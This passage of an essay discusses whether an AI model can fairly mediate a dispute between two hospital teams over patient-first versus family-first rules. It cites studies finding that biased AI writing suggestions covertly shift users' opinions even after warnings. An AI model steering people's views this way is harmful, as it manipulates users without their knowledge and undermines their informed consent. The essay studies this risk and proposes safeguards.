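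Comparing the two teams will not reveal an assumption they share. Suppose Side B's doctors trained with the same English-language textbooks as Side A's. They might accept "patient autonomy and its exceptions" as a natural heading, approve their summary, and rate the drafts as highly as Side A does. Every check in the table could then find no problem, even if many families in Side B's own city, whom nobody asked, would have described the matter quite differently. The Israeli and Palestinian reviewers may have had a similar blind spot, because everyone involved already believed in dialogue.

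Outsiders are more likely to notice such a frame. The hospitals could show the opening statement to patients, relatives or a chaplain and ask what assumptions they see in it. A panel of models might also identify some, if the models don't share the frame.

### Consent to a known lean

Even if the tests show that the model leans towards Side A, Side B may have good reasons to agree to use it, such as cost, speed or the lack of a better mediator. Many societies knowingly accept mediators with ties to one side, so it would be odd to forbid the same choice when the mediator is a machine.

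Consent doesn't make the model neutral, and some codes for human mediators require more than consent. Gerami quotes the Canadian Bar Association's model code, which defines impartiality as being unbiased towards the parties, their interests and the options they propose. Mediators who realize they can't stay impartial must tell the parties and withdraw. Under that rule, a mediator with a known bias towards one hospital's proposal couldn't just disclose it and continue.

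To give informed consent, Side B needs more specific information than "AI may reflect Western values". For example, it could be told that the drafts favoured the patient-first rule in 62% of runs on arguments both hospitals rated as equally strong. It would then know the direction and rough size of the lean in this dispute, and could ask for more family-first drafts or a different model.

Even a specific warning may not help people resist the bias as they read. Röttger and colleagues repeated their experiment with 669 new writers and warned some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited the AI's text no more often than the others and liked it just as much. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about public issues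 with suggestions from a biased AI. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift.

Those participants wrote alone, with no opponent who stood to gain from their mistakes. Side B has more reason to be careful, and a whole team will read the draft. But the results suggest that Side B shouldn't rely on its own vigilance. Its consent would be worth more if it came with the right to replace the model partway through and a change in procedure, such as reserving half the slate for drafts that start from Side B's rule.

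With those conditions, informed consent seems enough to justify using the model to mediate between the two teams. But the patients and families who will live under the rule have not consented, so the hospitals should have some of them read the drafts before anyone signs.
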